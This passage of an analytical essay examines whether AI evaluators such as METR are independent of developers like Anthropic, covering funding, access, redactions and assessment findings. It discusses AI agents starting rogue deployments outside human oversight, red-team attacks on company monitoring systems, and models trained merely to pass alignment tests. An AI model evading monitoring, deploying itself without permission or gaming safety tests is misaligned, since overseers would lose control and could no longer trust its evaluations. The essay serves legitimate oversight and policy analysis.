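Moving the burden of proof to developers would not remove the need for evaluators, because someone competent would still have to check each safety case for mistakes. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of flaws in a staff survey. Few readers outside the field could have found those flaws, and METR had the help of nonpublic material. If releases depended on the quality of safety cases, reviewers would have more work and developers would have more reason to mislead them. METR acknowledged in 2025 that its practices at the time would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review.

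The same case shows a possible drawback of a strict rule. METR still accepted Anthropic's conclusion, based on evidence that emerged only after the release of Claude Opus 4.6. If Anthropic had needed to prove safety in February, it might have had to withhold the model, and some of this reassuring evidence would not have existed. A rule could allow limited use to gather evidence, but then people would be using the model before it was proven safe.

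The adviser has a good reply to the problem of finding a judge. If reasonable experts disagree about whether a research programme is about to cause human extinction, the adviser says, that disagreement is enough reason to halt it. The judge then needs much less skill, because nobody has to estimate the risk precisely. But the judge still has to decide which experts are reasonable, and a few respected dissenters could be enough to stop every frontier project, which would amount to a ban. The adviser wants superintelligence banned and would not mind. Anyone who wants development to continue under conditions needs a lower standard of proof, and therefore a judge who can tell a good safety case from a bad one.

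A government agency could decide what is safe instead of a private evaluator, but the question of whom to trust would remain. Hatheway warned that a federal review staffed from the intelligence agencies and influenced by large technology companies would be no better than relying on the discretion of a few executives.

Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* argues that public understanding would suffer if companies were open only about their safety cases. It recommends risk reports instead, which would compile the evidence on current and near-future catastrophic risk at a company. One reason to agree is that a company that needs a safety case to release a product has an incentive to leave out whatever weakens the case. A regulator could ask for both documents, but it would then need someone to compare them.

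### Whether evaluators lend credit to unsafe conduct

The ControlAI adviser also thinks that the presence of evaluators does harm. They test models for free, list developers as partners and say little about extinction, and the public may take their silence to mean that the situation is not urgent. Gyges (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, goes further in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff to check Anthropic and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has there. To Gyges, presenting METR as a check is suspicious enough to look like an attempt to evade oversight.

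Gyges does allow that Amodei may have meant something more modest or communicated the policy badly. There is no evidence that Anthropic brought METR in to avoid stronger oversight. But a developer can gain credit from an evaluator's involvement without any such plan, as happened when people mistook ARC's informal tests of GPT-4 for an audit. METR corrected that impression because, one of its staff later explained, it did not want to "accidentally safety-wash", or make companies look safer than they are. The UK AI Security Institute likewise says it does not aim to designate any system as safe. Such disclaimers help careful readers, but a customer who sees METR's name in a launch announcement may never see them.

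Evaluators can add to the problem by letting companies drop out quietly. METR offered participants in its pilot Frontier Risk Report a "silent exit option", and says its need for strong working relationships with companies influenced this choice. The option may have made companies more willing to join, but it also means that readers of a report produced this way may not learn that a company started and then left.

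METR's assessment of Anthropic in November is the best evidence against the charge. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls it the most influential new evidence behind a wave of much more urgent warnings about AI. An evaluator inside Anthropic made people more worried about the company's work, even though it agreed that the immediate risk was low. METR also discusses catastrophe openly. Its "About" page states that humanity could lose control of AI systems more capable than people, so the adviser's count of only two search results for "extinction" on its website is a poor measure.

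Evaluators should tell the public when they find that a model cannot yet cause a catastrophe, even though some readers sympathetic to the adviser would have them publish only what encourages caution, because people who hear good news may relax too soon. Legislators and companies would soon learn to discount an evaluator that published only bad news, and they would not believe it when it needed to warn them.

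The adviser also says that evaluations have drawn money and attention away from laws. This complaint rests partly on the claim that no regulation requires outside audits or action after a worrying result. The Illinois act and the European code largely address the lack of required audits, but not the lack of required action.

Defenders of evaluators reply that evaluators' work makes laws easier to pass. A legislature can more easily require something that already exists than create an agency and leave it to work out the technical details. They also point to American drug regulation, which grew stronger in stages. In 1962, after a public outcry over a disaster, Congress made manufacturers prove both safety and efficacy, and it could build on earlier laws. AI has at least one partial parallel. Responsible scaling policies began as voluntary commitments, and Illinois auditors will soon check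 whether developers follow similar frameworks. We can't tell from that history whether campaigners could have won a stricter law if they had spent the same effort on it.

### Cotra's case for open evidence

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, considers verifying and auditing worthwhile aims for outside groups but thinks people discuss them as if the science were further along than it is. Auditors can check a claim only if it is precise enough to be shown false. Cotra says AI companies rarely make such claims about loss of control, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. An outsider could neither confirm nor refute OpenAI's thresholds in the gpt-oss review, for example, because the company did not disclose them.

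There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. A company can report good scores on alignment tests, but its training may only have taught the model to do well on them.

Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to behave more like scientists than inspectors. They would form hypotheses about a risk, test them in several ways, and publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack was close to this model. The investigators mainly examined how the agents had behaved, and they did not need OpenAI to make a safety claim first. In July, METR had published an outline of the questions such investigations should answer, the access they might need, and how investigators should share the findings.

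Cotra gives three reasons for publishing the evidence and not just a verdict. One is that companies could learn from one another. To copy a rival's method of training or monitoring its models, a developer needs enough detail to try it on its own systems. Legal and social obstacles make it hard for competitors to share such details privately, so researchers read one another's public reports, which usually leave out the practical details they need.

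Publication would also bring scientists who don't work for AI companies into the discussion of safety standards. At present they know too little to contribute much. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but gain much less than company employees from moving quickly, so Cotra expects standards written with their help to balance safety and speed differently.

Her last reason is that others could judge the evaluators. If a team examines a company and reports only an overall opinion on its safety, nobody else can tell whether the team did good work. If it explains its evidence and methods, other researchers can spot a careless or overly friendly evaluator, and a company will find it harder to benefit from hiring one. Outsiders would still have to trust evaluators to be honest, but they would no longer have to trust them to get every difficult judgement right.

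This answers part of the worry about lending credit, since a reader could judge the evidence instead of relying on the evaluator's name. It also differs from the reasoning behind Anthropic's embedded programme. Anthropic says some safety information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it shows that information to evaluators and has them share evidence and "reasoned conclusions". The more evidence a company withholds, the more the public has to rely on the evaluator's judgement.

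Cotra accepts that full openness is impossible. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. The November assessment posed a bigger problem for openness, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the material was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their own AI research. A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones said the report was "missing too much". Cotra hopes that companies will learn from one another, but this is more realistic for monitoring methods than for evidence about the speed of research, because a company loses more by sharing that evidence with rivals.

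### What METR claims for itself

METR's description of its own role is closer to Cotra's view than to the idea of a gatekeeper. METR says it publishes research and assessments so that the public, governments and companies can make informed decisions. When it denied having audited GPT-4 or Claude, it added that its priority was the science of evaluation and that it did not need to be an auditor to succeed. Governments, company teams or other outside groups could use its methods.

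According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, METR's president, Chris Painter, says it is accountable to "the public and the public's well-being". That describes whom METR aims to serve, but the public has no formal way to appoint or dismiss its leaders. This matters less while METR supplies evidence that people can reject, but it would matter a great deal if METR could stop a model.

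### Evidence without a duty to act

Published evidence can reach people who do have power. Painter gave the US Senate written testimony on 30 September about the Hugging Face attack and wider patterns in such incidents. Senator Josh Hawley had already sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack as part of plans for a Senate investigation, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026). The attack was so serious that senators would probably have taken an interest without METR, but detailed findings make it harder for a company to give vague answers.

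Questions from senators do not necessarily change a company's conduct. The advice that OpenAI took on gpt-oss was relatively easy to follow. A company would have much more reason to ignore a finding that called for months of delay.

Cotra does not expect evidence to be enough by itself. She wants the industry to develop shared technical standards, which would then be enforced on every company, including internationally. Publishing evidence prepares for this. In an earlier interview, she said she did not know what tests would convince her that a model had a deeply rooted motivation not to escape human control, and that she wanted a "forcing function" to make companies develop persuasive ones. A rule that stopped developers until they had such tests would be a forcing function, so her position on this point is close to the ControlAI adviser's.

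They differ more about what should happen while the science is immature. The adviser thinks companies should stop. Cotra says that companies that proceed should slow down on their own whenever safety requires it. There is some precedent for this, since Anthropic and OpenAI both reported slowing some training after the summer's incidents, but each company decided for itself how long to wait. Nathan Calvin complains, in a list that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, that the third version of Anthropic's scaling policy dropped the company's unilateral commitment to slow or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk.

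The main weakness in Cotra's plan is how long it would take, especially given her own forecasts. By November she was saying that some evidence, taken naively, implied extreme superintelligence within a year. If that is right, researchers would have less than a year to produce the evidence the plan needs, agree on standards and persuade several governments to enforce them.

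## Ties of money, staff and outlook between evaluators and developers

Readers who can see an evaluator's evidence still have to trust that the evaluator gathered it honestly. In September 2026 several critics said that METR could not judge Anthropic honestly because of METR's donors, its staff and their friendships. Some of these ties are real, but the critics' conclusions go well beyond what those ties support.

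### METR's money and its rules

METR is funded by donations. Its 2024 tax filing shows $13.6 million in contributions, and in August 2026 it announced around $71 million in commitments from the previous six months. The news site Protos doubled that figure to get "annualized" funding of $142 million, but donors may spread a commitment over several years, so the total does not show how much METR can spend in a year.

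METR's first large institutional funding came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the initiative raised about $38 million for a joint effort with the research organisation RAND to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities, of which about $17 million went to METR. METR also lists as supporters Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK AI Security Institute. It also lists Longview Philanthropy, Effektiv Spenden and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR* describes all three as closely linked to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and gives AI risk a high priority.

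METR's list of donors omits amounts and ends with "many others", so outsiders cannot use it to work out how much METR depends on any one donor. Some of that information may be secret, since METR's confidentiality policy covers funding and relationships with developers, and sorts information into six levels, from public to internally siloed (METR, 2026).

METR's rules on company money are stricter than those of most evaluators. It accepts no compensation for assessing risks from frontier models and cannot take donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. As stated, the donation rule does not cover people who only own shares in a company. METR also promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in the relevant assessment.

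METR does accept free tokens, the units in which developers measure and sell the use of their models. It calls the quantity "significant", and Gyges, the newsletter writer who doubts that METR can check Anthropic, says the tokens are worth millions of dollars. An evaluator has to use a model to test it, and access to unreleased models is not for sale. But METR also uses the tokens for its own research and engineering. Those tokens are closer to a donation, because METR would otherwise have to buy them.

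According to its *Progress Report* (2025), METR continued to help AI companies develop their safety policies, a role that an accounting firm would have to consider carefully. If METR later assesses how well such a policy works, it is partly reviewing its own advice. It earns no fee for the advice, so it lacks Arthur Andersen's motive at Enron, but it could still be slow to see faults in an approach it helped design. METR staff also contributed to AEF-1, a standard on the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations, so they helped write the test of independence that others might apply to them.

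### The allegations of September 2026

On 14 September, two days after Amodei proposed METR as an example of an embedded evaluator, the Substack author Kevin Bass claimed in a long post on X that METR depends financially on the rising value of Anthropic's shares (Bass, 2026). He called the evaluator "on Anthropic's payroll" and asked Congress to investigate. The post had nearly 5 million views when Protos covered it in *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, and Protos warned that it had not evaluated whether the post was true. The New York Post wrote about donations to METR from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who invested early in Anthropic. Sacks had already complained about METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

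| Alleged link | Status | METR's published position |
|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz's foundation holds Anthropic shares | Documented, but the size of the stake is uncertain | Its donor list names neither Moskovitz nor his foundation |
| Moskovitz's money pays for METR | Disputed; critics have traced only indirect routes | It relies on a wide range of independent donors |
| Tallinn invested in Anthropic and gives to METR | Documented | It lists recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, his channel for giving |
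| Paul Christiano led the organisation where METR began | Documented; a current role at METR is unsupported | It has been a separate nonprofit since December 2023 |
| A former head of a major AI-safety funder works at Anthropic and is married to its president | Documented; influence over METR is unsupported | It discloses conflicts that it cannot remove |
| METR employs people from OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic | Documented | It has disclosed strong social ties to company staff |
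| Anthropic pays METR or directs its findings | Unsupported | It takes no money from AI companies, but accepts free tokens |

Forbes reported that Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved Anthropic shares into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. In November 2025 it estimated that the shares were worth $500 million, and it later said they made up at most 0.8% of the company. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, they would be worth at most $7.7 billion. Bass gives that maximum as their actual value.

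Bass also claims that the shares make up most of the portfolio of Good Ventures, the couple's foundation. Protos found $10.1 billion in assets in the foundation's latest available tax filing, which does not name Anthropic because it groups private investments into generic categories. If the filing counted the shares at $500 million, they are now worth the full $7.7 billion, and nothing else has changed, the foundation would have $17.3 billion. Anthropic would account for about 45% of that, a very large share for one company but less than half of the portfolio. A foundation with billions in other assets would also survive Anthropic's collapse, whereas Bass's argument depends on METR's funders going under with the company.

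Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in the foundation and bring him "no personal benefit". This answers any suggestion that he profits from favourable evaluations, but not Bass's better point that the foundation can give away more money when Anthropic's value rises.

It is also hard to show how much of this money reaches METR. Good Ventures is the founding partner of Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work formerly called Open Philanthropy, but the two are legally separate. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said the shares did not literally go to his organisation. METR's list of donors does not include Coefficient. By contrast, the *Funders* page of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists a grant of $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026 alone.

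Gyges describes two indirect funding routes from Coefficient to METR. Coefficient, under its old name, funded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. More recently, METR received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected RAND to pass the money to METR, but admits to having no proof. If the $10 million is part of the $71 million that METR announced in August, it makes up about 14% of the total. Losing that share would set METR back, but it could probably continue operating.

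Tallinn's donations are much smaller. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* records $120,000 from him in 2025 and a further matching pledge of $428,000. The New York Post put his giving to METR at $752,000, about 1% of the commitments announced in August. The wiki rates its own record as only partly confirmed, because its automatic check matched the total to a grant Tallinn had made to SecureBio. SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, so a second group assessing Anthropic has taken money from one of its investors.

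Holden Karnofsky, Coefficient's former chief executive, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario Amodei's sister. According to Gyges, METR thanked Karnofsky in some of its early work, and several prominent METR employees used to hold senior roles at Coefficient. These facts show that METR's people and Anthropic's leaders belong to the same small circle, but not that Karnofsky has any say in METR's findings.

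Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, previously worked at OpenAI, where he overlapped with METR's founder, Beth Barnes. He led the Alignment Research Center when it hired her to run the project that became METR. METR's website did not list him among its technical or operations staff in November 2026, so critics who cite him are describing METR's origins, not its current management.

Barnes had worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI. Among her staff, Tom Cunningham came from OpenAI, Josh Engels from DeepMind and Joe Benton from Anthropic. METR's staff page listed Benton on 22 November but no longer listed him two days later. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that it works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff.

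Bass alleges that Anthropic built a larger scheme in which its investors pay both for frightening news about AI and for the evaluators who offer a remedy. His main example is the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. Coefficient's records show two awards to Tarbell totaling $3.7 million, and Tarbell acknowledges that Coefficient supplied most of its funding as of 2025. Tarbell says donors do not control its reporting. A common funder can also amplify certain views without anyone coordinating them. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) concluded that there was no evidence of a coordinated strategy of regulatory capture, or of METR acting on Anthropic's instructions.

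### Four kinds of dependence

An evaluator can depend on a developer's fees, on donors, on continued access, or on a professional community it shares with developers. Some of these ties could make an evaluator too harsh, though people often treat all four as reasons to expect lenient findings.

Fees from developers mostly encourage evaluators to be lenient, though a firm that also sells further tests or security work can gain business from a worrying result. METR has largely removed its financial dependence on developers by refusing payment from them.

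Donors are a more complicated influence. Many donors fund work on AI risk because they fear a catastrophe, and they might lose interest in an evaluator that kept finding nothing to worry about. This would encourage METR to overstate the danger from every company's models. A donor who owns Anthropic shares also has a financial interest in Anthropic's success, which could encourage METR to be lenient toward that company or harsh toward its rivals.

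Even then, it is not always obvious which findings would help Anthropic. A report that its models are extraordinarily capable may alarm regulators while impressing customers and investors. Anthropic would find it much harder to benefit commercially from a report that it cannot control those models, or that its managers ignored warnings. So METR's willingness to publish alarming findings about capabilities is fairly weak evidence of its independence from Anthropic, weaker than its willingness to criticise the company's safeguards and reasoning.

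METR's most serious dependence is probably on developers for access, because even $71 million in donations would not get it into a company that refused to admit it. Experts cited by Reuters were concerned that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften its language or leave the most awkward question for next year, and it could do either without changing any numbers. The pressure is the same at every developer that decides who gets access, so it would not necessarily favour Anthropic over OpenAI. The contracts on access and publication can strengthen or weaken this pressure.

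Shared careers and beliefs could bias a finding in either direction. Evaluators may give the benefit of the doubt to a friend who works at a developer. If they also share that friend's belief that loss of control is the chief danger, they may be too quick to see signs of it. Former employees can have grievances as well as loyalties, and Barnes was openly critical of OpenAI when she worked there. The hope of a future job at a developer may also influence evaluators. METR's *Careers* says its base salaries are competitive with those at top AI labs, which should reduce the temptation, but it mentions nothing comparable to shares in a fast-growing company.

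Gyges argues that METR's staff would probably fail the independence rules for accountants, under which an auditor who had lived with or dated someone at the client would generally have a conflict of interest. Such a rule would be hard to apply in a field with so few experts, but METR could keep the people with the closest ties off a particular assessment. Gyges also suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts and publish the result. This seems sensible, since the firm could examine donor records and personal relationships that METR has good reasons not to publish in full.

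These biases would not simply cancel out, because METR could overstate the danger from AI in general while understating Anthropic's share of it. Readers of a single report on Anthropic could not tell if this had happened.

### Evaluators that sell their services

Apollo Research's model is nearly the opposite of METR's. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says Apollo generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price. It argues that evaluators should be paid as they are in larger, well-established industries, at least until the field develops something better. Apollo refuses payment that depends on the outcome. It accepts contract payments but no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and it removes anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from that evaluation.

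These rules prevent a developer from buying a particular result, but they don't remove the hope of another contract. That matters for Apollo because only a few developers need its work on covert misbehaviour. Apollo's published recusal rule also concerns money, so it would not by itself exclude someone whose close friend works at the client. But a fee makes the relationship easy to see, and Apollo has less need than METR to keep worried donors interested.

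Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially. Accenture is a difficult case. It is so large that losing Anthropic as a client would not threaten its survival, so in that sense it is more independent than any small nonprofit. But its managers would still have a lot to lose from a falling-out, because of the two companies' planned investment in evaluation and their separate business partnership. That partnership is also the kind of outside business that the evaluators wanted to rule out in their open letter.

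Goodfire, Irregular and Vals AI, which runs benchmark tests of models, are companies too. They do not appear to have published terms as specific as Apollo's, so outsiders can't tell what share of their income comes from the developers they assess or whether any of it depends on results. The lack of detail doesn't mean their work is biased. But METR discloses more than they do, so it is odd that METR has faced most of the criticism about money.

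Developers can also pay for the creation of new tests. Tarantola reported in *Anthropic aims to fix one of the biggest problems in AI* that in July 2024 Anthropic offered to fund outside groups to build them, including tens of thousands of questions and tasks that would challenge graduate students. Paying someone to write a test is less troubling than paying for a verdict, because other people can examine the test and run it on other models. But Anthropic would choose which proposals to fund, and a group hoping for more money might avoid proposing a test that would embarrass it.

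### What evidence of bias would look like

The clearest evidence of bias would be METR judging similar facts differently at different companies. Checking for this requires assessments that cover the same question with roughly the same access, and METR has produced very few of those. From October 2025 to early November 2026, METR listed seven reviews, evaluations and attack exercises involving Anthropic, three involving OpenAI, and none devoted to Google or Meta. The list is incomplete because it omits METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before the model's release in November 2025. METR plainly knows Anthropic best, but the imbalance could easily reflect which companies invited it in.

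The closest match is the pair of three-week attacks on the companies' monitoring systems. Testers found new vulnerabilities in both, which gives no sign of favouritism, but the results are not a sound basis for ranking the companies because the systems and the testing teams differed.

In its written assessments at both companies, METR offered some criticism or caveats and then agreed that the immediate danger was low. We would expect this if METR were fair and the danger really was low, but also if METR were too gentle with everyone who gave it access. METR's public criticism of Anthropic's reasoning in May is some evidence that it was not too gentle. Its November finding on the early-warning threshold was also unwelcome to Anthropic, but is weaker evidence because it concerned capabilities.

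One METR study provides some evidence against the suspicion that the organisation always exaggerates. In a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source programmers, METR found that they systematically overestimated how much AI tools helped them. That result was equally awkward for companies selling such tools and for anyone warning that AI would soon automate its own development. An organisation that cared only about raising the alarm could have left it unpublished. One such result can't establish that METR is neutral, particularly as forecasts of rapid progress have come to rely on its best-known finding, that the length of tasks AI can complete had doubled about every seven months for six years.

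A better test would give several teams the same evidence with the company's name removed and compare their conclusions. Disguising a frontier developer would be difficult, because its documents and models contain many clues to its identity. A simpler option is to let an evaluator with different donors and professional background repeat METR's work with the same access. In October METR was the only evaluator with employee-like access at Anthropic, so no other evaluator could have done this.

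## Who controls access and publication

Anthropic chose to make METR its only evaluator with employee-like access, and it could give a second team the same access at any time. A developer that invites evaluators also decides how many people to admit, what they can see and how much they can publish. These terms vary widely, even between two engagements with the same evaluator and company.

| Engagement | Length and team | Access | Can the developer block publication? | What can it remove? | Can the evaluator say so? |
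|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, at four companies | Covered 16 February to 16 March 2026; two METR researchers led it | Each company's most capable internal models and nonpublic information on how it used and monitored them | No, but a company could quietly drop out first | Any nonpublic information about itself | Yes, but METR noted only removals it thought highly relevant |
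| METR's acceleration assessment at Anthropic | 11 weeks; about 2.5 full-time staff | Internal data and about 15 interviews | It left METR free to share its main conclusions | Any nonpublic information | Yes, including whether findings depended on it |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | From October 2026; six people | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | No | Information in narrow categories fixed in advance | Yes, including whether the removals were justified |
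| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review of one chapter of a risk report | Narrow | Yes | Anything, since it must approve the text | Presumably only with Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four months; six people | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | Not because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion | Yes, including how the removals limit its conclusions |

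A developer can keep information from the public by redacting a finished report, leaving the information out of the report in the first place, or refusing to show it to the evaluator. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic supplied the unredacted original, and METR judged the redactions against four criteria, including their scope. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic did not ask it to comment on any specific redactions in the February 2026 risk report, but that report relied heavily on nonpublic evidence such as internal test suites and a staff survey. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. A report with no visible redactions can therefore still lack much of what a reader would need to check it.

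### The Frontier Risk Report

In the broadest of these engagements, METR investigated whether AI agents inside the developers could start a rogue deployment, in which agents run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to those models' raw reasoning. They also shared nonpublic information about how they used and monitored AI and the pace of progress. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra led the work, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*.

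METR considered which harmful actions agents could take (means), whether they might attempt them (motive), and whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards (opportunity). Its evidence came from its own tests, information from the companies, published system cards and the three-week attack on Anthropic's monitoring. METR concluded that internal agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected such deployments to become considerably more robust within months. 80,000 Hours' summary left out "plausibly", which makes the finding sound firmer than METR's version.

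None of the four companies could veto METR's public report. METR first wrote each company a private report, and the companies approved which nonpublic information it could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, sent them a draft a week before publication to give them notice, and made minor edits in response to their comments. This was an improvement on earlier agreements, some of which had required METR to submit its reports for approval.

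METR warned that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. A company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its information. Companies with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to withdraw, so those that remain in such a report may look safer than the industry as a whole.

Participants could also remove or anonymise any nonpublic information about themselves. METR mentioned a removal only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some interesting supporting detail was removed without any mention.

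METR admitted that its need for good relations with the companies, which was one reason for the silent exit, had also affected smaller judgement calls. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. In some cases it also left out an unflattering claim, but said this was because the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

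METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing suggests that it changed its main finding to please anyone. Still, most of the choices it describes would tend to make the companies look better or make it harder to see which was worst. The missing comparisons between companies may be the most serious loss. A customer or regulator reading the report cannot tell which of the four had the weakest monitoring, so that company has less reason to improve its monitoring.

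### How fast Anthropic was speeding up

METR examined Anthropic much more deeply between 12 August and 29 October 2026, when it assessed how much AI was accelerating the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the free tokens Anthropic supplied mostly for data analysis. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of the material it saw, which included test scores for unreleased models, the history of improvements in training efficiency, spending on AI agents, and internal documents on AI's autonomous research contributions. Two Anthropic researchers who knew the subject especially well met METR often. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics.

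METR's central figure comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into a single score. METR found that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that other ways of analysing the data gave results between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that this lower figure might arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

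The ratio also depends on whether the earlier pace was normal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the score used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, a ratio of 1.9. If 14 points a year would have been typical, recent progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as usual. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR itself raised the possibility that the earlier pace was unusually slow, and warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate real improvement. But the index could understate future progress if Anthropic automates more of its research.

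METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought AI was probably responsible for most of the current acceleration, though other causes had likely played a large part in late 2025. People were still directing the research, and AI was mainly assisting them. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this finding, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail.

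Access to unreleased models changed the estimate. Infobae notes that Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.7, and that METR's figure was higher because it included newer internal models. Mowshowitz writes that, with released models alone, someone could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. An outside evaluator who tested only released models might have reached that reassuring conclusion.

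### The redactions and Anthropic's reason for them

Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information from METR's report of about 100 pages, and it removed most of the key evidence. METR could still disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed.

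According to Mowshowitz, the missing material included METR's analysis of bottlenecks. Readers are therefore least able to check a finding that METR itself was unsure about and that matters a lot for predicting how fast AI will improve next year. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

*Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic's Sam McCandlish defended the redactions. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but thought giving others "a roadmap" for going faster would worsen the risks that worried METR. He also said METR had been completely free to form its own conclusions, many of which matched his, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

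Critics, including Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, replied that the public had received a verdict without the evidence for it. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thought them worth accepting if Anthropic would not otherwise have allowed the investigation.

McCandlish's safety argument is reasonable. If faster AI research is dangerous, publishing instructions for it could add to the danger. But the argument only justifies keeping the evidence from people who might use it. Anthropic could have let a government agency or a second evaluator read the full report in confidence and judge whether METR's conclusions followed from the evidence. The suggested congressional subpoena of Anthropic would be a cruder way to get the same result. Anthropic also decided alone what was too sensitive to publish, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

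When a company controls the published version of a report, the public can miss details that only people with access to the private version can compare. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's public August risk report acknowledged a marked speed-up from AI but placed it short of a doubling. In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic considered that figure more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and it thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public wording was defensible, but it hid how close the estimate was to a doubling. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates"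 the acceleration.

### Anthropic's three tiers

The embedded programme that Anthropic announced on 15 October is separate from the acceleration assessment and has different terms. Reuters describes three tiers of evaluator. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators may challenge in public. Third-tier evaluators have employee-like access and publication rights similar to those of the second tier.

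SecureBio is in the first tier. Anthropic has said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freer publication after its current review, but it has no obligation to do so. This gives a new evaluator a reason to please the company while the evaluator has the least freedom to publish. It may also be a sensible precaution with an organisation that Anthropic does not yet know well, especially when the subject is biological weapons.

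METR's six staff are in the third tier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Clubic reports that Anthropic worries architecture details could leak because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share these details, after internal approval, when they really matter.

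Because of the same worry, even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. This restriction protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also prevents most of METR's experts from helping the team's six members or catching their mistakes before publication.

METR's right to publish is stronger than it was in the acceleration assessment. Anthropic can now remove only information in narrow, predefined categories, rather than anything that is not public. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* gives customer data, privileged information and certain architectural details as examples. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

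How much this changes will depend on the exact categories. Anthropic also counts information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive, and most of the evidence on acceleration was of that kind. If the categories cover such information, METR could face the same problem again. Reuters was told that this was a sticking point in the negotiations, because the facts a company most wants to protect can also be those an evaluator needs to assess a risk.

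### OpenAI's November agreements

OpenAI said its four evaluators could receive some of the same resources as its own researchers, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of a model saved during training. Each team's access and publication rights depend on its project.

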